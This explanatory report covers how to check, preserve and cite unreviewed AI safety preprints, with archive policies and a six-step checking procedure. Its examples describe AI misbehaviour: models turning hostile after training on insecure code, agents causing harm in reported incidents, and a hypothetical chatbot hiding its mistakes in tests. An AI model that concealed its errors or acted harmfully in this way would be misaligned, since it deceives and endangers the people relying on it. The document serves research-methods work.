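- A company that had run such an experiment would have little reason to hand all the data to one student in the first year of a doctorate.
- Nearly every outcome gave a clear result in the expected direction.
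- The paper measured how much new materials resembled old ones with a technique that is difficult even for specialists, and gave hardly any details.

In a simpler error, one table marked an estimate of 0.195, with a standard error of 0.105, as significant at the 1 per cent level. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives 1.86. Chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about 6 per cent of the time, so the result misses even the usual 5 per cent level. A referee who spotted this would probably have asked for a correction, and the author could have fixed the table without anyone examining the underlying data.

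The referees of an economics journal are normally economists, but recognizing several of the warning signs required knowledge of materials science or of how industrial laboratories work. An AI safety paper can raise the same difficulty. For instance, a study of whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack needs a reader who understands laboratory work as well as one who understands language models.

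Expertise did not guarantee that readers would spot a flawed paper, either. The physicist who wrote the forum post had read the paper before MIT's announcement and noticed that it showed no expertise in materials science, but still took its findings at face value. The blogger had seen the press coverage, thought the results unsurprising and did not open the paper. Results that people already expect get less scrutiny. The experts were surprised by "Emergent Misalignment", which held up, but many of them thought Toner-Rodgers's discredited finding was reasonable.

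### A disavowed paper is hard to remove

MIT told Toner-Rodgers to ask arXiv to withdraw the paper. He had not done so by 16 May 2025, and MIT wrote to arXiv itself. The university understood that only authors could submit such requests, but it argued that the paper might break arXiv's code of conduct and asked arXiv to mark it as withdrawn.

The forum post's title was premature because, as a reader pointed out in the comments, MIT had disavowed the paper but nobody had yet retracted it. There was also no journal article to retract.

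In December 2025 EconPapers, an index of economics research, still displayed the full abstract of Toner-Rodgers's paper with no warning. Its entry lists a May 2025 revision, which could be the withdrawal, since arXiv counts a withdrawal as a new version, but the entry does not identify it as one. The European Central Bank's web page for Lagarde's speech carried no correction in July 2026. Someone who finds the paper through the index or the speech would have to search for its title to learn that MIT does not trust it.

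### Would public comments have helped?

The blogger argues that comments on arXiv could have ended the affair much sooner. A materials scientist had probably read the paper and seen that it could not be right, but had no quick way to tell the economists discussing it. A comment beneath the abstract would have reached both groups.

This argument has some merit. The reader who raised concerns had to take them to Acemoglu, and MIT then investigated confidentially. A public comment would have stayed visible during the investigation, and an official at the Congressional Research Service might have seen it.

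But Robert Palgrave, a professor who had criticised earlier claims about AI and new materials, had already expressed doubts on Twitter when the paper came out. His main objection then was that the "novelty" of a material is hard to define, which gave readers reason to distrust one measurement but not the whole dataset. His list of more serious problems and the blog post both appeared only after MIT's statement, which made it easier to explain what was wrong with the paper.

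Comments also depend on volunteers, and Lorig concedes that there are few. Toner-Rodgers's paper would surely have attracted some comments, given its fame, but a little-known AI safety preprint with the same faults might not. Anonymous comments could also harm an honest author, who may need weeks to answer a confident accusation that a stranger wrote in a minute.

Public comment worked for İlter's preprint on fabricated references, where one reader's question led to the withdrawal of a badly wrong figure. The question was specific, İlter was willing to check the figure, and the data needed to do so were available. Nobody outside had the data for Toner-Rodgers's paper, so a commenter could have shown that the paper was implausible but not what, if anything, had happened at the company.

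### Ten papers without an independent check

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety research needs stricter standards than ordinary machine learning, where a new model that does well on 99.9 per cent of tasks is a success. A safety claim may depend on the other 0.1 per cent. Navaie proposes eight rules, one of which would require researchers to commission at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim.

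Navaie looked at ten papers to see how far current practice falls short. Four were about training models with human feedback, three about testing models for dangerous behaviour, two about interpretability and one about robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim.

The sample is tiny, and Navaie did all the coding alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have classified the papers in the same way. The result comes with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 27.8 per cent. When a sample of n papers contains no examples, the upper end of this type of interval is:

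1.96² ÷ (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 ÷ (10 + 3.84) = 0.278

If 27.8 per cent of all alignment papers cited an independent check, a random sample of ten would contain none about 4 per cent of the time. Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common. That follows only if the ten papers are typical of the field and were coded correctly, because the interval accounts only for chance in sampling. The full study will use two coders and cover at least 30 papers. If it also finds none, the upper limit will fall to about 11 per cent.

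Another limitation is that the pilot counted only checks that a paper itself mentions, so it missed any made after the paper was last revised. "Emergent Misalignment" would probably have scored zero when it appeared, even though later studies confirmed it, and AdvBench would score zero although Chao and colleagues have since examined it in detail. The pilot therefore measures how often authors arrange a check in advance or revise their paper to mention one, not how often other people test a safety paper afterwards.

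The same ten papers did better on openness. Nine had a substantial discussion of limitations or remaining risks, though Navaie calls this a deliberately low bar. Only one met the standard for disclosing its methods and materials. Four reported a system's worst-case behaviour, and these were the four papers on dangerous behaviour and robustness, where such testing is the subject.

### When a replication fails

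If more people tried to repeat AI safety experiments, some attempts would fail for reasons unrelated to the original claim. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) gives a measure of this, though for reported incidents rather than research papers. It describes ROGUE-AI, a system that reads reports of AI agents causing harm, recreates the situation in a simulation, and tests whether a model does the same thing.

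Five models reproduced the harm in 57 of 108 reported cases. ROGUE-AI then examined the 51 failures. It ran the same simulation with older, weaker models if the original model seemed to have avoided the harm, and changed the simulation before rerunning it if the simulation seemed to be at fault. This reproduced the harm in another 39 cases, bringing the total to 96, or 89 per cent.

The remaining 12 reports described the harmful command but little of what led up to it, so the system had to guess the missing context. These reports may still be accurate.

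The final figure is somewhat high because ROGUE-AI rechecked only the failures. Repeated attempts under changed conditions give a model more chances to do harm for a reason other than the one reported. Still, the rise from 53 to 89 per cent is large enough that a single failed replication is weak evidence against a safety paper, especially if the replicating team used a newer model or had to guess the prompts. A failure is stronger evidence when the original authors have supplied their materials and agree that the attempt was fair.

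### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

The four papers here were chosen because their histories differ. MIT disavowed one of them, but a sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate what share of influential preprints are unsound.

A longer list of famous papers would not solve the problem, because mistakes in famous papers are more likely to be found. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 preprints are famous, and that 10 per cent of each group are wrong. The famous papers are widely read, so readers find eight of the ten that are wrong, but they find only nine of the 90 in the other group because few people read those papers.

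| | Preprints | Wrong | Known to be wrong | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 100 | 10 | 8 | 8% |
| Obscure | 900 | 90 | 9 | 1% |

The famous preprints look eight times less reliable even though the two groups are equally sound, and 81 of the 83 undiscovered errors are in papers that hardly anyone has read. The true error rates could also differ, because surprising claims attract more attention than modest ones and may be wrong more often. Some papers are famous only because they failed. The scandal over Toner-Rodgers's paper, for example, may have made it known to more people than its findings did.

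"Failure" would also need a definition. AdvBench has duplicate questions and a poor scoring method, but other researchers still used 18 of its requests in their own benchmark. JailbreakBench contained a false statement that did not affect its results. Counting both as failures would group them with a paper whose data MIT does not trust.

A real estimate would require a random sample of AI safety preprints from a given year, drawn before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers would decide what counted as a serious error, then try to reproduce the main result of every paper, including the obscure ones. Navaie's larger study will draw a random sample and record which checks the papers cite and how they report their work, but it won't assess whether their conclusions are right.

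## Will the paper, its data and its code still be there in ten years?

A paper on arXiv or Zenodo will probably still be readable in 2036, but its experiment may no longer be repeatable. The DOI, the file and the experiment depend on different organisations, and any one of them can fail while the others survive. Crossref's *DOI resolution and deposit outage on 17 March 2026* describes a day when following a journal article's DOI could lead to an error even if the article was still on the publisher's server. When a Zenodo deposit is deleted, its DOI still works but leads to a notice instead of the paper. An AI safety paper's DOI and PDF may both survive, but its experiment can't be repeated if it tested a chatbot that its maker has since switched off.

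### How Zenodo stores a file

CERN keeps two copies of each Zenodo file on different disk servers, according to Zenodo's page *Infrastructure*. Every day it backs up new and changed files to a second storage system about 3.5 kilometres away. It keeps the last seven daily, five weekly and six monthly backups.

Zenodo stores two checksums for each file, because if damage went unnoticed for long enough, every remaining backup could contain the damaged version. A checksum is a short string that a program calculates from the file's contents, and even a small accidental change almost certainly produces a different string. The storage system uses one checksum to detect and automatically repair damaged files. Zenodo's own software uses the other to detect changes that it did not make itself. Both are MD5 checksums, which work well against accidents but are weaker against fraud, because people know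 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum.

The files also need a working database, which holds their descriptions and locations. In August 2018 Zenodo imported two million grant records so quickly that the database server's disk filled up. The database crashed, then crashed again while restarting and corrupted some of its tables. Nielsen (2018), in *Major database incident*, reports that three senior engineers took almost 60 hours to bring the site back. They could have restored a backup from that morning much sooner, but Zenodo would have lost more than six hours of new records. Their repair recovered everything except the last 20 minutes before the crash. The files were safe throughout, although nobody could open them.

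Heavy traffic has caused more recent problems. Guglielmetto-Chaleard and Hinge (2026), in *Zenodo performance*, blame slow pages and failed downloads partly on crawlers and AI systems that send Zenodo large numbers of requests. In May 2026, an attempt to cope with this load caused a security failure that gave some visitors access to other people's accounts for about two days. Reliable storage can't protect records from this kind of access. The failure affected about 3,000 accounts, and Tarocco (2026), in *Session exposure incident*, reports that one visitor accidentally published a record in somebody else's name. Zenodo fixed the problem and found no downloads of restricted files.

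### How long CERN and arXiv can promise

Zenodo has committed to keeping deposits for as long as CERN exists. According to *Zenodo*, a guide from IPBES (the intergovernmental body on biodiversity), this covers both the files and their metadata. CERN dates from 1954 and has planned experiments more than 20 years ahead, so deposits look safe for ten years.

*Infrastructure* calls Zenodo a "marginal activity" that runs on equipment and services CERN already needs for physics. This makes Zenodo cheap to keep going, but CERN could continue to exist and still stop paying for it. The page also places all of Zenodo's equipment on CERN's premises and describes no full copy at another institution.

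arXiv does have outside copies. In February 2026 it announced agreements with Portico, a nonprofit preservation service, and TIB, the German national library of science and technology in Hanover. Both will keep arXiv's papers in a "dark archive", which readers can't use unless arXiv becomes unable to provide the papers itself, according to the press release republished by Library Technology Guides (2026). TIB had started its copy before there was a formal agreement. Universitätsbibliothek TUHH's *#OAWeek2025* (2025) connects that decision with political pressure on American science and the fear that somebody might force arXiv to close.

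A funding shortfall is a less dramatic risk. arXiv spent about $6.7 million in its 2025 financial year and ran a deficit of $297,000, which Cornell's technology campus covered. Physics Today reported in May 2026 that arXiv had raised enough for its first three years as an independent nonprofit, and that the Simons Foundation had committed to support it for at least five. Neither covers the full ten years to 2036. If arXiv ran out of money, Portico and TIB could still make the existing papers available, but researchers would need somewhere else to post new ones.

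### Changes in the first 30 days

Zenodo's depositors can also remove or replace their own files. In December 2025, Zenodo gave them more freedom to do so, as OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025) explains. For 30 days after publication, they can change or delete a record without asking anyone. After that, Zenodo's support team reviews deletion requests, which must include a short justification.

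Once the month is over, changing the files is harder than deleting the record. According to its help page *Manage files*, Zenodo allows changes only in "duly justified cases", such as a copyright infringement or the exposure of personal data. It recommends publishing a new version instead, which leaves the old one in place.

The 30-day rule creates a problem for anyone who cites a new deposit, because its files can change after the citation. Suppose a team posts a paper on Zenodo reporting that a chatbot hid its mistakes in 31 of 100 tests. A reader cites it ten days later, using the version DOI. On day 25 the team finds that a script counted some answers twice, and replaces the PDF.

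| Day | What happens | Result in the PDF behind the version DOI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team publishes the paper | 31 of 100 |
| 10 | The reader downloads and cites it | 31 of 100 |
| 25 | The team replaces the PDF | 13 of 100 |
| After 30 | The team can no longer replace it freely | 13 of 100 |

A Zenodo version DOI refers to fixed files only after the first month following publication, and even then Zenodo can allow an exception. If a reader cites a figure as 31 and it is then corrected to 13 in a replacement file, the DOI stays the same, and anyone who later checks the citation may conclude that the reader misquoted the paper.

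A reader who kept the original PDF could compare its checksum with the one Zenodo now lists and prove that the two files differ, but couldn't prove which one was on Zenodo on day 10. CERN's backups might still contain the old file for some months, but they exist for repairs and readers can't search them.

The team could have avoided this by publishing the corrected paper as a second version. The reader's DOI would then still lead to the version with 31, and the Zenodo page would link to the newer one. The one advantage of correcting the file in place is that nobody can download the wrong figure by mistake.

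Depositors can edit the title, description and other metadata without any such time limit. Documentation for InvenioRDM, the software behind Zenodo, suggests telling them that they can do this "at any time" (InvenioRDM's *Record deletion*). A paper's title on Zenodo can therefore change years after someone cites it, even if the PDF does not.

### What remains of a deleted or withdrawn paper

When a depositor deletes a Zenodo record, a tombstone page takes its place. DataCite's *Best Practices for Tombstone Pages* recommends that the page give the full citation, the DOI and a reason for the removal. A reader can then confirm that the paper existed and that the DOI was not mistyped, but can't read the paper.

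Zenodo can also remove deposits that are spam or fall outside its rules. In 2024, OpenAlex cleared out Zenodo records that had vanished, which suggests that many deposits disappear. Many may have been spam, but OpenAlex's note gives no breakdown, so we can't tell from it how often sound research is lost.

Other archives have stricter rules on deletion. ACDGuide's *Further information*, a guide for people who publish data, reports that Figshare, another general archive, allows new versions but not deletion. Dryad, which specialises in research data, removes data only over concerns about privacy or ownership.

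arXiv is also stricter. Withdrawing a paper there only adds a notice as the latest version, and the earlier versions stay readable. According to arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article*, they carry a banner that warns readers about the withdrawal. Authors must give a suitable reason, and arXiv does not accept "a journal has published it" or "we are updating it". It handles copyright infringements separately.

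In the invented example, a reader who had cited version 1 on arXiv could still show where the figure of 31 came from. But an unsound paper also stays available, and anyone who saved a direct link to the PDF can open it without seeing the banner on the paper's page.

arXiv withdrawals are rare. *WithdrarXiv* (Rao, Young and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn papers and the comments explaining why, from the archive's whole history up to September 2024. arXiv now holds over three million papers, so that is roughly one withdrawal for every 200. The collection covers all of arXiv's subjects, and it can't include the bad papers that nobody has withdrawn.

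### Papers that exist only on a website

Some AI safety research appears only on a company's website or a forum, where no archive's rules protect it. The table compares what can happen to a paper in each place.

| Where the paper is | Can its authors replace the text under the same link? | What readers find after a removal |
|---|---|---|
| Zenodo, first 30 days | Yes | Tombstone page |
| Zenodo, later | Only with Zenodo's agreement | Tombstone page |
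| arXiv | No, a change creates a new version | Notice of withdrawal, with earlier versions still readable |
| Company site or forum | Usually | Whatever the site's owner leaves there, possibly an error page |

A company may remove a safety report because it has redesigned its website, closed a research team or stopped selling the model. A forum post may disappear when its author deletes their account. Sometimes the text has only moved, and readers can find it by searching for the title. A page that has changed without notice can mislead readers more than a dead link, because they won't know to look for an older copy.

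Even a low failure rate adds up over ten years. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary web link has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year.

1. The chance that one link survives a year is 0.95.
2. The chance that it survives ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.
3. If a paper needs three such links, to its code, its data and a technical report, the chance that all three survive is 0.60³, or about 22 per cent.

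The third step assumes that the links fail independently. Links to the same company's site often don't, because one redesign can break all of them at once. The chance that they all survive and the chance that they all break are then both higher than they would be if the links failed independently.

Authors can reduce the risk by depositing a copy of a web page. In August 2026 Zenodo added a viewer for WARC files, a standard format for archived websites, so readers can browse a saved page on Zenodo itself. A safety team that publishes an interactive report on its own site could deposit a WARC copy and give readers a DOI for it. Anyone else would first need to check the copyright, since Zenodo holds depositors responsible for doing so.

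### Benchmarks that nobody updates

For AI safety itself, the best available figures are for benchmarks. Developers usually put a benchmark's code on GitHub, a site for sharing and revising software, and often put its questions on Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and AI models. Of the 195 benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue, 137 (70 per cent) have a stale GitHub repository and 96 (49 per cent) have a stale Hugging Face dataset.

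Solanke does not define "stale", which normally means not updated for a while. The figures are hard to interpret without knowing how long. A limit of six months would catch many healthy projects, whereas a limit of three years would suggest that most of these benchmarks have been abandoned. The percentages are also shares of all 195 benchmarks. If some never had a Hugging Face dataset, the stale share of those that did is higher than 49 per cent.

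A list of harmful requests remains readable without updates, and researchers comparing a model from 2026 with one from 2023 need the list to stay the same. But its faults remain too, so AdvBench's repeated bomb-making requests will distort scores for as long as people use the original list.

Code becomes unusable sooner than a list of questions does. A test program from 2023 probably relies on dozens of software packages and on a company's API for querying its model. New releases of the packages or changes to the API can make the program fail on a new computer, even if its own files are intact. A maintainer can fix this in an afternoon, but if the repository is no longer maintained, each new user has to fix it alone.

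Solanke proposes treating maintenance as part of a benchmark's quality, and checking it before using a set of benchmarks to decide whether a model is safe to release. That seems sensible for benchmarks in regular use. But a lack of maintenance would be a poor reason to dismiss an old result, since its authors may have finished the work and moved on.

### What a Zenodo copy of the code preserves

A GitHub repository belongs to its owner, who can rewrite or delete it. Zenodo can keep a separate copy. van Geest and Duchemin (2025), in *Introduction to Zenodo*, describe the link between the two sites, which works in four steps:

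1. The owner connects the repository to a Zenodo account.
2. When the code is ready, the owner publishes a "release" on GitHub, which is a named snapshot of the files.
3. Zenodo copies the snapshot, creates a record and registers a DOI. It takes the authors' names and other details from a file in the repository if there is one.
4. Each later release becomes a new version on Zenodo, with its own version DOI.

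If the owner deletes the repository, the Zenodo copy remains. It also shows which code the team used for the paper, while the live repository may have changed since. Zenodo copies only published releases, so teams have to remember to publish one. If the last release came before the final experiments, the archived code may not produce the paper's results.

The Zenodo copy contains only what was in the snapshot. If the program downloads its questions from Hugging Face each time it runs, the copy doesn't include them. It also lacks the GitHub discussions in which users reported bugs, and it lacks the outside software packages unless the team included them. A list of the exact package versions makes the program easier to run later, and a container, which bundles a program with the software it needs, helps more.

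Losing these materials would make a paper much harder to check. The AI agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested did much worse on papers without released code, and a paper whose links all stop working leaves readers without code too. The effect of losing the code may be slightly smaller than that comparison suggests, because authors who release everything may also write clearer papers.

### Models that companies switch off

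Many AI safety experiments test a commercial model that runs only on its maker's computers, so researchers never have a copy of it. When the company retires the model, nobody outside the company can run the experiment again, even with the archived code. Before then, the company may revise the model but keep its name, so a repeated test can give different answers for no visible reason.

If a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can be downloaded, anyone who has them can go on running the model after its maker stops supporting it. Chao and colleagues compared scorers for JailbreakBench and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B were about equally good, but only Llama-3-70B has downloadable weights.

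Somebody has to keep the model weights, which can be too large for a single Zenodo record. Llama-3-70B has about 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Zenodo's standard limit is 50 gigabytes per record, and OpenAIRE's *Zenodo* mentions a one-off quota of 100 gigabytes that depositors can request. A model with 8 billion weights needs only 16 gigabytes, so it could be deposited there if its licence allows redistribution.

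Researchers can sometimes keep studying a result after the model it was first found in is retired. "Emergent Misalignment" began with GPT-4o, but the effect also appears in other models, so researchers can still test the general claim after GPT-4o is retired. However, they will no longer be able to check how often GPT-4o itself gave harmful answers.

A failed replication is also harder to explain once the original model is unavailable. The ROGUE-AI system could test whether a failure was due to using a newer model, but only because older models were still available.

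The best substitute for a retired model is a full record of the exact questions, the settings, the model's dated name and every answer. A researcher in 2036 could use those files to rescore the answers with a better method, and might find that the original scorer had counted harmless answers as harmful. But the researcher could not ask the model new questions or test whether it would give the same answers twice.

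## How should an unreviewed paper be checked and cited?

The six steps below test one claim, not a whole paper. The quickest checks come first, because a short search may show that the authors have withdrawn the paper, which would make the rest unnecessary. Stopping at a step means leaving the claim out until somebody has settled the problem, without implying that the authors are wrong or dishonest.

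### Step 1: find out what has happened to the paper since

A reader should start from the paper's page on arXiv or Zenodo, not from a saved PDF, and check for a newer version or a withdrawal notice. On arXiv, the reader should also check for a journal reference. According to the help page *To replace an article*, authors can add a journal reference or DOI without creating a new version, so a paper still at version 3 may have passed peer review since the reader last saw it. arXiv leaves revisions after version 5 out of its daily subscription emails, so even people who read those emails regularly can miss a late correction.

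Many authors never add the journal's details to the preprint's record, and indexes often fail to match the preprint with the published version. It's worth searching the web for the title, then for the first author's name with a few words about the subject, in case the title has changed. It's also worth checking OpenReview, where the large machine-learning conferences handle their reviews. ICLR's public reviews include those of withdrawn papers, and withdrawals are common. ICLR (2026) reported that authors withdrew 5,042 of that year's 19,525 valid submissions. NeurIPS (2026) publishes a rejected paper only if its authors opt in, so a lack of NeurIPS reviews doesn't show that the paper was never submitted there.

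The check ends if the authors have withdrawn the paper, their institution has disavowed it, or a later version drops the claim. If there is a published version, the remaining steps use that. A rejection does not end the check, but the reviews may describe a flaw to look for in step 4.

### Step 2: identify the authors and their interests

Readers have to trust that a reported experiment took place, so at least one author should be traceable through a staff page, earlier papers or an ORCID record with some history. The invented experts on Zenodo would fail this test. Readers should also ask who gains from the result. A company testing its own chatbot has an interest in the outcome, as does a campaign group that raises money by warning about chatbots.

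Machine-learning preprints often have no statement about funding or conflicts of interest, because the conferences ask for a public one only later. NeurIPS requires one in the final version of an accepted paper, covering funding and other financial relationships over the previous 36 months. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors to disclose conflicts when they submit, but ICML initially shows these disclosures only to a few organisers and publishes a summary only if it accepts the paper. A missing statement in an AI safety preprint is therefore weak evidence that the authors are hiding something.

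A reader has reason enough to stop if no author can be traced or if an affiliation turns out to be false. If an author has a stake in the result, that is a reason to want outside confirmation, but not to stop. An author's identity matters less for a proof or a philosophical argument, since a reader can follow the reasoning without trusting whoever wrote it.

### Step 3: test a sample of the references

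The reader should first open the references that support the claim, because a real paper may not contain what the citing author attributes to it. The reader should then pick ten others at random and compare the title, authors and year of each with the real work, to check whether the list as a whole is sound.

Ten checks usually expose a list with many fabricated references but can easily miss a single one. For a paper with 30 references, the chances are:

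| Fabricated references in the list | Chance that ten random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 10 | Over 99% |

If three of the 30 references are fabricated, for example, a reader who checks 10 at random will miss all three only if they are among the other 20. The chance of that is 20/30 × 19/29 × 18/28, or 28 per cent.

A reader should stop if a reference behind the claim doesn't exist or doesn't support it, or if the sample contains two or more fabricated references. If the sample contains only one fabricated reference and it is unrelated to the claim, the reader should check the rest of the list before deciding, because someone who didn't check the references may not have checked the results either.

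### Step 4: read the methods behind the claim

ICML asks its reviewers to check "whether hypotheses are actually tested by the experiments" and whether the claims follow from the results. It warns them that this is often the slowest part of reviewing, but a reader who needs only one claim from a paper has less to read.

To assess the invented paper's report that a chatbot hid its mistakes in 31 of 100 tests, a reader needs to know which model the team used, what counted as hiding a mistake, who or what judged the answers, and whether the instructions encouraged the chatbot to hide anything. The reader also needs to know how many different tasks the team used. With 100 separate tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 41 per cent. If the team set ten tasks ten times each, the uncertainty about how the chatbot would behave on other tasks could be much larger.

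The check can stop if the paper doesn't explain how the team got the figure, or if the team measured something other than what the claim describes. For example, a chatbot that confidently gives a wrong answer may have made a mistake without hiding it, so counting such answers doesn't measure concealment. AdvBench's phrase matching had a similar fault, because an answer without a refusal isn't necessarily harmful.

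### Step 5: look for code, data and independent replication

A link to code or data is worth opening to check that the files are there. If the raw results are available, a reader can try to recompute the number behind the claim. For example, counting 31 cases in a file of 100 takes a few minutes and could reveal that a script counted some of them twice.

A reader can then search the papers that cite the unreviewed one for a replication by a team with no authors in common. Rerunning the original code can confirm that the authors reported its output correctly, but it also repeats any bug. A test with new code, new questions or another model is more convincing.

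Researchers shouldn't rely on an unreviewed paper if the released data contradict its claim, or if a fair attempt to repeat the experiment has failed and the authors can't explain why. Missing code alone needn't rule out citing the paper for a minor point. A safety team may have good reasons to withhold prompts that make a model produce dangerous instructions. But without the code or data, readers have to take the authors' word for the result.

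### Step 6: decide how much the claim can bear

How strong the evidence must be depends on what somebody will do with the claim. Let p be the probability that it is true, B the net gain from acting on it if it is true, and C the loss from acting on it if it is false. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose the claim is that training a model on one harmful task can make it hostile in general. The gains and losses below are invented.

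| Action | Gain if true | Loss if false | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher spends two days on a trial experiment | 20 days saved | 2 days | 9% |
| A regulator makes companies report such training | $20 million | $2 million | 9% |
| A regulator bans such training without a licence | $40 million | $60 million | 60% |

A promising preprint could justify the trial experiment and might also justify the reporting rule, which is cheap and easy to reverse. The licence needs much better evidence, such as replications by independent teams on several models, data that outsiders can inspect, and advice from a specialist in each field the paper covers. The economists who praised Toner-Rodgers's paper lacked such specialist advice.

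Steps 1 to 5 don't produce an exact value for p, but a reader can often tell whether a claim is closer to 9 or 60 per cent. The reader should stop if the action requires more confidence than the evidence gives. For a literature review that only notes that researchers have raised a concern, step 1 and a quick look at the methods are usually enough.

### A worked example: "Emergent Misalignment"

Suppose a writer preparing a briefing for a regulator has a saved PDF of the "Emergent Misalignment" preprint. The writer wants to claim that a model trained on insecure code gives harmful answers a fifth of the time.

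1. The reviewed version has a different title, so the writer searches for "Betley" and "misalignment" instead. The writer finds no reason to stop and switches to the *Nature* article.
2. The authors are traceable. They include Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Such a group may have an interest in an alarming result, so outside confirmation would be valuable.
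3. The claim rests on the team's own experiment, so few references bear on it directly. The ones to open first are any that the team cites for its training data and test questions.
4. The comparison with the original model supports the claim that the training caused the change. But the 20 per cent figure comes from one model and one set of questions, so the writer has to drop "a fifth of the time" as a general rate.
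5. Two later studies reproduced the effect, though one found that it varied greatly between questions.
6. The evidence is strong enough to tell a regulator that the effect exists and that companies should test for it. It is too weak to set a legal limit based on the 20 per cent figure.

What the writer can say changes with the evidence:

| Evidence available | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| The preprint alone, early 2025 | In an unreviewed experiment, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to about 20 per cent of one set of questions after training on insecure code. |
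| The *Nature* article, January 2026 | Training on insecure code can make several models behave badly in unrelated conversations. |
| The article and later studies | Several teams have found that narrow harmful training can cause wider misbehaviour, though how much varies between questions. |
| None of these | Models trained on insecure code are hostile a fifth of the time. |

The second wording is broader than the first because the article covers more models, not simply because reviewers approved it.

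### How to write the reference

A reference should lead to the text that supports the claim. Writers should cite the published version if it supports the claim. If only the preprint contains the result, they should cite the preprint and say so. If the published version dropped or changed the result, they should normally leave it out, unless they are writing about the paper's history.

For a preprint, give the authors, the full title, the date of the version, its number, the archive, the DOI and the word "preprint". arXiv's DOI leads to whichever version is newest, so *Submission Version Availability* recommends the identifier with the version number at the end. Here is a correct reference to the first version of the preprint in the example:

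> Betley, J., Tan, D., Warncke, N., Sztyber-Betley, A., Bao, X., Soto, M., Labenz, N., & Evans, O. (2025, February 24). *Emergent misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs* (Version 1) [Preprint]. arXiv:2502.17424v1. DOI: 10.48550/arXiv.2502.17424

And a faulty one:

> Betley, J., et al. (2025). Emergent misalignment. *Nature*. DOI: 10.48550/arXiv.2502.17424

The faulty reference mixes two documents. Its DOI leads to arXiv, but *Nature* published the article in 2026, under another title and with a different DOI. A reader would think the text had passed review in 2025 and couldn't tell which version the writer had used.

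A writer citing a particular result on Zenodo should use the version DOI, as in "We used version 1.2 of this test suite." The Turing Way, an open handbook on research practice, recommends the concept DOI for referring to a work in general, for instance in teaching materials or in documentation that recommends a program. A statement such as "the team maintains a test suite for deception" can therefore use the concept DOI. Files in a deposit less than a month old may still change, so the writer should keep a copy and record the date of access.

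Style guides differ over the details. The University of Canterbury's *Informally published works* describes the style of the American Psychological Association (APA), which many social scientists use. It advises citing the formally published version of a reviewed work if possible. For papers on an archive, the year is normally enough, but a work that has been updated needs the exact date of the revision. APA's model reference for a preprint names the archive but omits the word "preprint". This can mislead readers, because archives may also hold reviewed manuscripts, as Augusta University's *APA 7th Citation Guide* points out. The correct reference above roughly follows APA's order and adds "preprint".

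Medical journals have more explicit guidance on citing preprints. In its *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) tells journals to put "preprint" after the reference and to consider saying so in the text as well. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a similar format for applicants for funding. According to the Becker Medical Library at Washington University, they must give the DOI, the document type, any version details and, if relevant, the date they cited it.

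### What conferences, publishers and funders require

The three big machine-learning conferences differ on whether authors may leave out an unreviewed paper. NeurIPS treats arXiv papers and published papers alike, and ICML doesn't distinguish between reviewed and unreviewed work either. In 2026, NeurIPS generally counted papers that appeared after 1 March as contemporaneous. It would not reject a submission because of a comparison with them, but it still expected authors to cite and discuss them. ICML doesn't require authors to discuss work that became public less than two months before its deadline.

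ICLR told its 2026 reviewers that arXiv is not a peer-reviewed venue, so authors need not compare their work with a paper that appears only there, however old it is. ICLR strongly encouraged authors to cite such papers if they knew of them, but reviewers could not reject a submission for omitting the comparison.

Suppose a test of chatbot deception went on arXiv in June 2025 and nobody reviewed it. Authors submitting related work to ICLR in September 2025 could leave out a comparison with it. By ICML's deadline in January 2026, the paper would have been public for seven months, so ICML's exception for recent papers would not cover it. NeurIPS would also treat it as prior work later that year. ICML and NeurIPS would require authors to cite the paper if it had influenced their work, however recent it was.

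These rules cover who deserves credit and what authors must compare their work with, but not whether the earlier paper is correct, so a citation in a NeurIPS paper doesn't mean that NeurIPS considers the preprint reliable. ICLR's rule is easier for authors who can't keep up with arXiv to follow, but it lets them ignore an unreviewed paper that reported the same result first. NeurIPS does hold authors responsible for their references and treats fabricated ones as a breach of its code of conduct.

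ICMJE concentrates instead on reliability and urges caution with preprints that no journal has published after some time. It sets no fixed limit because the right interval depends on the subject and on why the author is citing the paper. This caution makes sense in medicine, where researchers normally send their work to journals. A long delay is weaker evidence of a problem in AI safety, because some widely used papers, including the one that introduced AdvBench, remain preprints.

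NIH's *Interim Research Products* accepts preprints as evidence in grant applications. To be recognised as a product of NIH funding, a preprint must include a statement that it has not been peer-reviewed and a declaration of any competing interests. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, calls preprints "a form of publication" in its *Discussion document on Preprints* (2018). COPE raises concerns about verifying them and leaves journals to develop their own policies. Neither body wrote its document specifically for AI safety.

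### Advice to depositors

Once a journal or conference has published a paper, its authors should add the published version's DOI to the archive's record, which makes most of these checks easier. ICMJE makes authors, not editors, responsible for this. On arXiv, they can do it without submitting a new version.

For other changes, authors should say what changed. The Turing Way recommends a list of changes with each new version, and suggests writing to people who have cited the work if the improvement is significant. Less helpfully, it recommends a separate deposit instead of a new version if citing the old version would no longer be valid. By that test, a paper with a serious error would need a separate deposit, although the handbook also lists fixing errors as a reason for a new version. A new version is better for a corrected paper, because readers of the old one can then find the correction.

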